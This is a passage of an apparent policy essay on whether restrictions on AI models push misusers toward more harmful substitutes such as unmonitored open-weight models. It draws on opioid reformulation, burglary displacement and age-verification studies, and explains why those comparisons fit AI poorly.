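The main difference between these results is how dangerous the alternative was. Ease of access doesn't fully explain them. Half of the blocked time did not move to an unrestricted pornography site, even though one was free and a few seconds away. Heroin was illegal and required a dealer, but enough people switched to it to cancel any gain that researchers could detect. A substitution rate of 50% leaves half of the benefit at a harm ratio of one, but at a ratio of 3.3 it would increase total harm by 65% of the harm the restriction was meant to prevent.

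Most AI restrictions should be less likely to push people toward a more harmful substitute, as happened with heroin, because the alternative is usually a weaker model with a harm ratio below one. The main exception is when the alternative is a model that people can use unmonitored.

The availability of substitutes matters more when it varies among the people affected, as it did between states with plentiful heroin and states with little. Access to AI models doesn't vary by location in the same way, since anyone with an internet connection can find the same downloads. The closest counterpart is variation in people's skill, money and hardware.

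Substitution also depends on how long the intent lasts. Addiction gives people a reason to keep looking for a substitute for months, and the effect on heroin deaths was still growing three years after the new pill arrived. Many burglaries, by contrast, depend on an opportunity the offender happens to notice, and someone who finds the window locked may not look for another. Similarly, limiting access to lethal means can prevent suicides because many suicidal crises are brief and people often don't turn to another method.

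People who misuse AI probably vary in how persistent they are. Righetti estimates that most novices would give up within three to six months, while a state programme or an established criminal group has a lasting purpose and staff who can look for alternatives. An analyst who borrows a substitution rate from another field should therefore choose a separate comparison for each type of actor instead of one for AI misuse as a whole.

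### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Crime prevention is the most encouraging of the three cases and probably the least like AI. A burglar has to travel to a new area, learn its layout and risk being noticed there. Someone refused by one AI model can try another and find out in seconds whether it has the same safeguards. Calculating the displacement quotient also requires a buffer zone where displaced crime would probably go and where police would record it, and nobody publishes comparable records for blocked AI users.

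OxyContin is a poor guide for different reasons. Few people are physically dependent on an AI model's help with malware, so the substitution rate among people addicted to opioids may overstate the rate among most AI misusers. Researchers could also observe the harm unusually well because it fell mainly on the people who switched, and death certificates often named the drug. When AI misuse harms someone, the victim is usually another person, who cannot know which model the attacker used or whether a different model had refused first.

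The age-verification laws look most like AI restrictions, since they involve identity checks, location blocks, VPNs and rival services with weaker rules. But running a large open-weight model or getting past a safeguard may take a great deal of skill, while watching a video on another site takes none. Brown and colleagues could also add up hours because they were studying time spent. Hours would be a poor measure of harm from AI, since an hour with a model might produce a clumsy phishing email or a serious attack on a hospital.

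Catastrophic harms are so rare that there is almost nothing to count. Even in Righetti's scenario with more capable AI, a restriction that halved the yearly risk would prevent only about one epidemic every two centuries, so no choice of control group could reveal the difference in time to be useful. The opioid studies had far better data, including more than 10,000 heroin deaths in 2014 alone, and still couldn't show whether total deaths had gone up or down.

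Researchers could apply these designs more easily to frequent harms such as fraud, for example by using the staggered safeguards proposed for AI. For an epidemic, they would have to measure earlier steps, such as whether blocked people find an alternative and how much progress they make with it, and then use judgement to estimate how those steps affect deaths. None of the three cases provides a way to check that estimate.

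The alternatives to a restricted AI model also change much faster than those in the other fields. Evans and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2012 because the potent opioid fentanyl began to spread in 2013 and made heroin deadlier. They still had more than two years of data in which heroin, the alternative, was fairly stable. AI researchers would not have that long, because the leading open-weight model's score on Moonshot's hacking test more than doubled between July and October 2026. During a three-month study like that of Lang and colleagues, a much more dangerous alternative could have appeared.

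A control group would not solve this problem, because the estimate would still average over older alternatives, and blocked users now have better ones. Publication adds to the delay. Brown and colleagues released their results in June 2026, 18 months after their data ended in December 2024. With the same delay, a study of AI misuse published now would describe the alternatives available in mid-2025.
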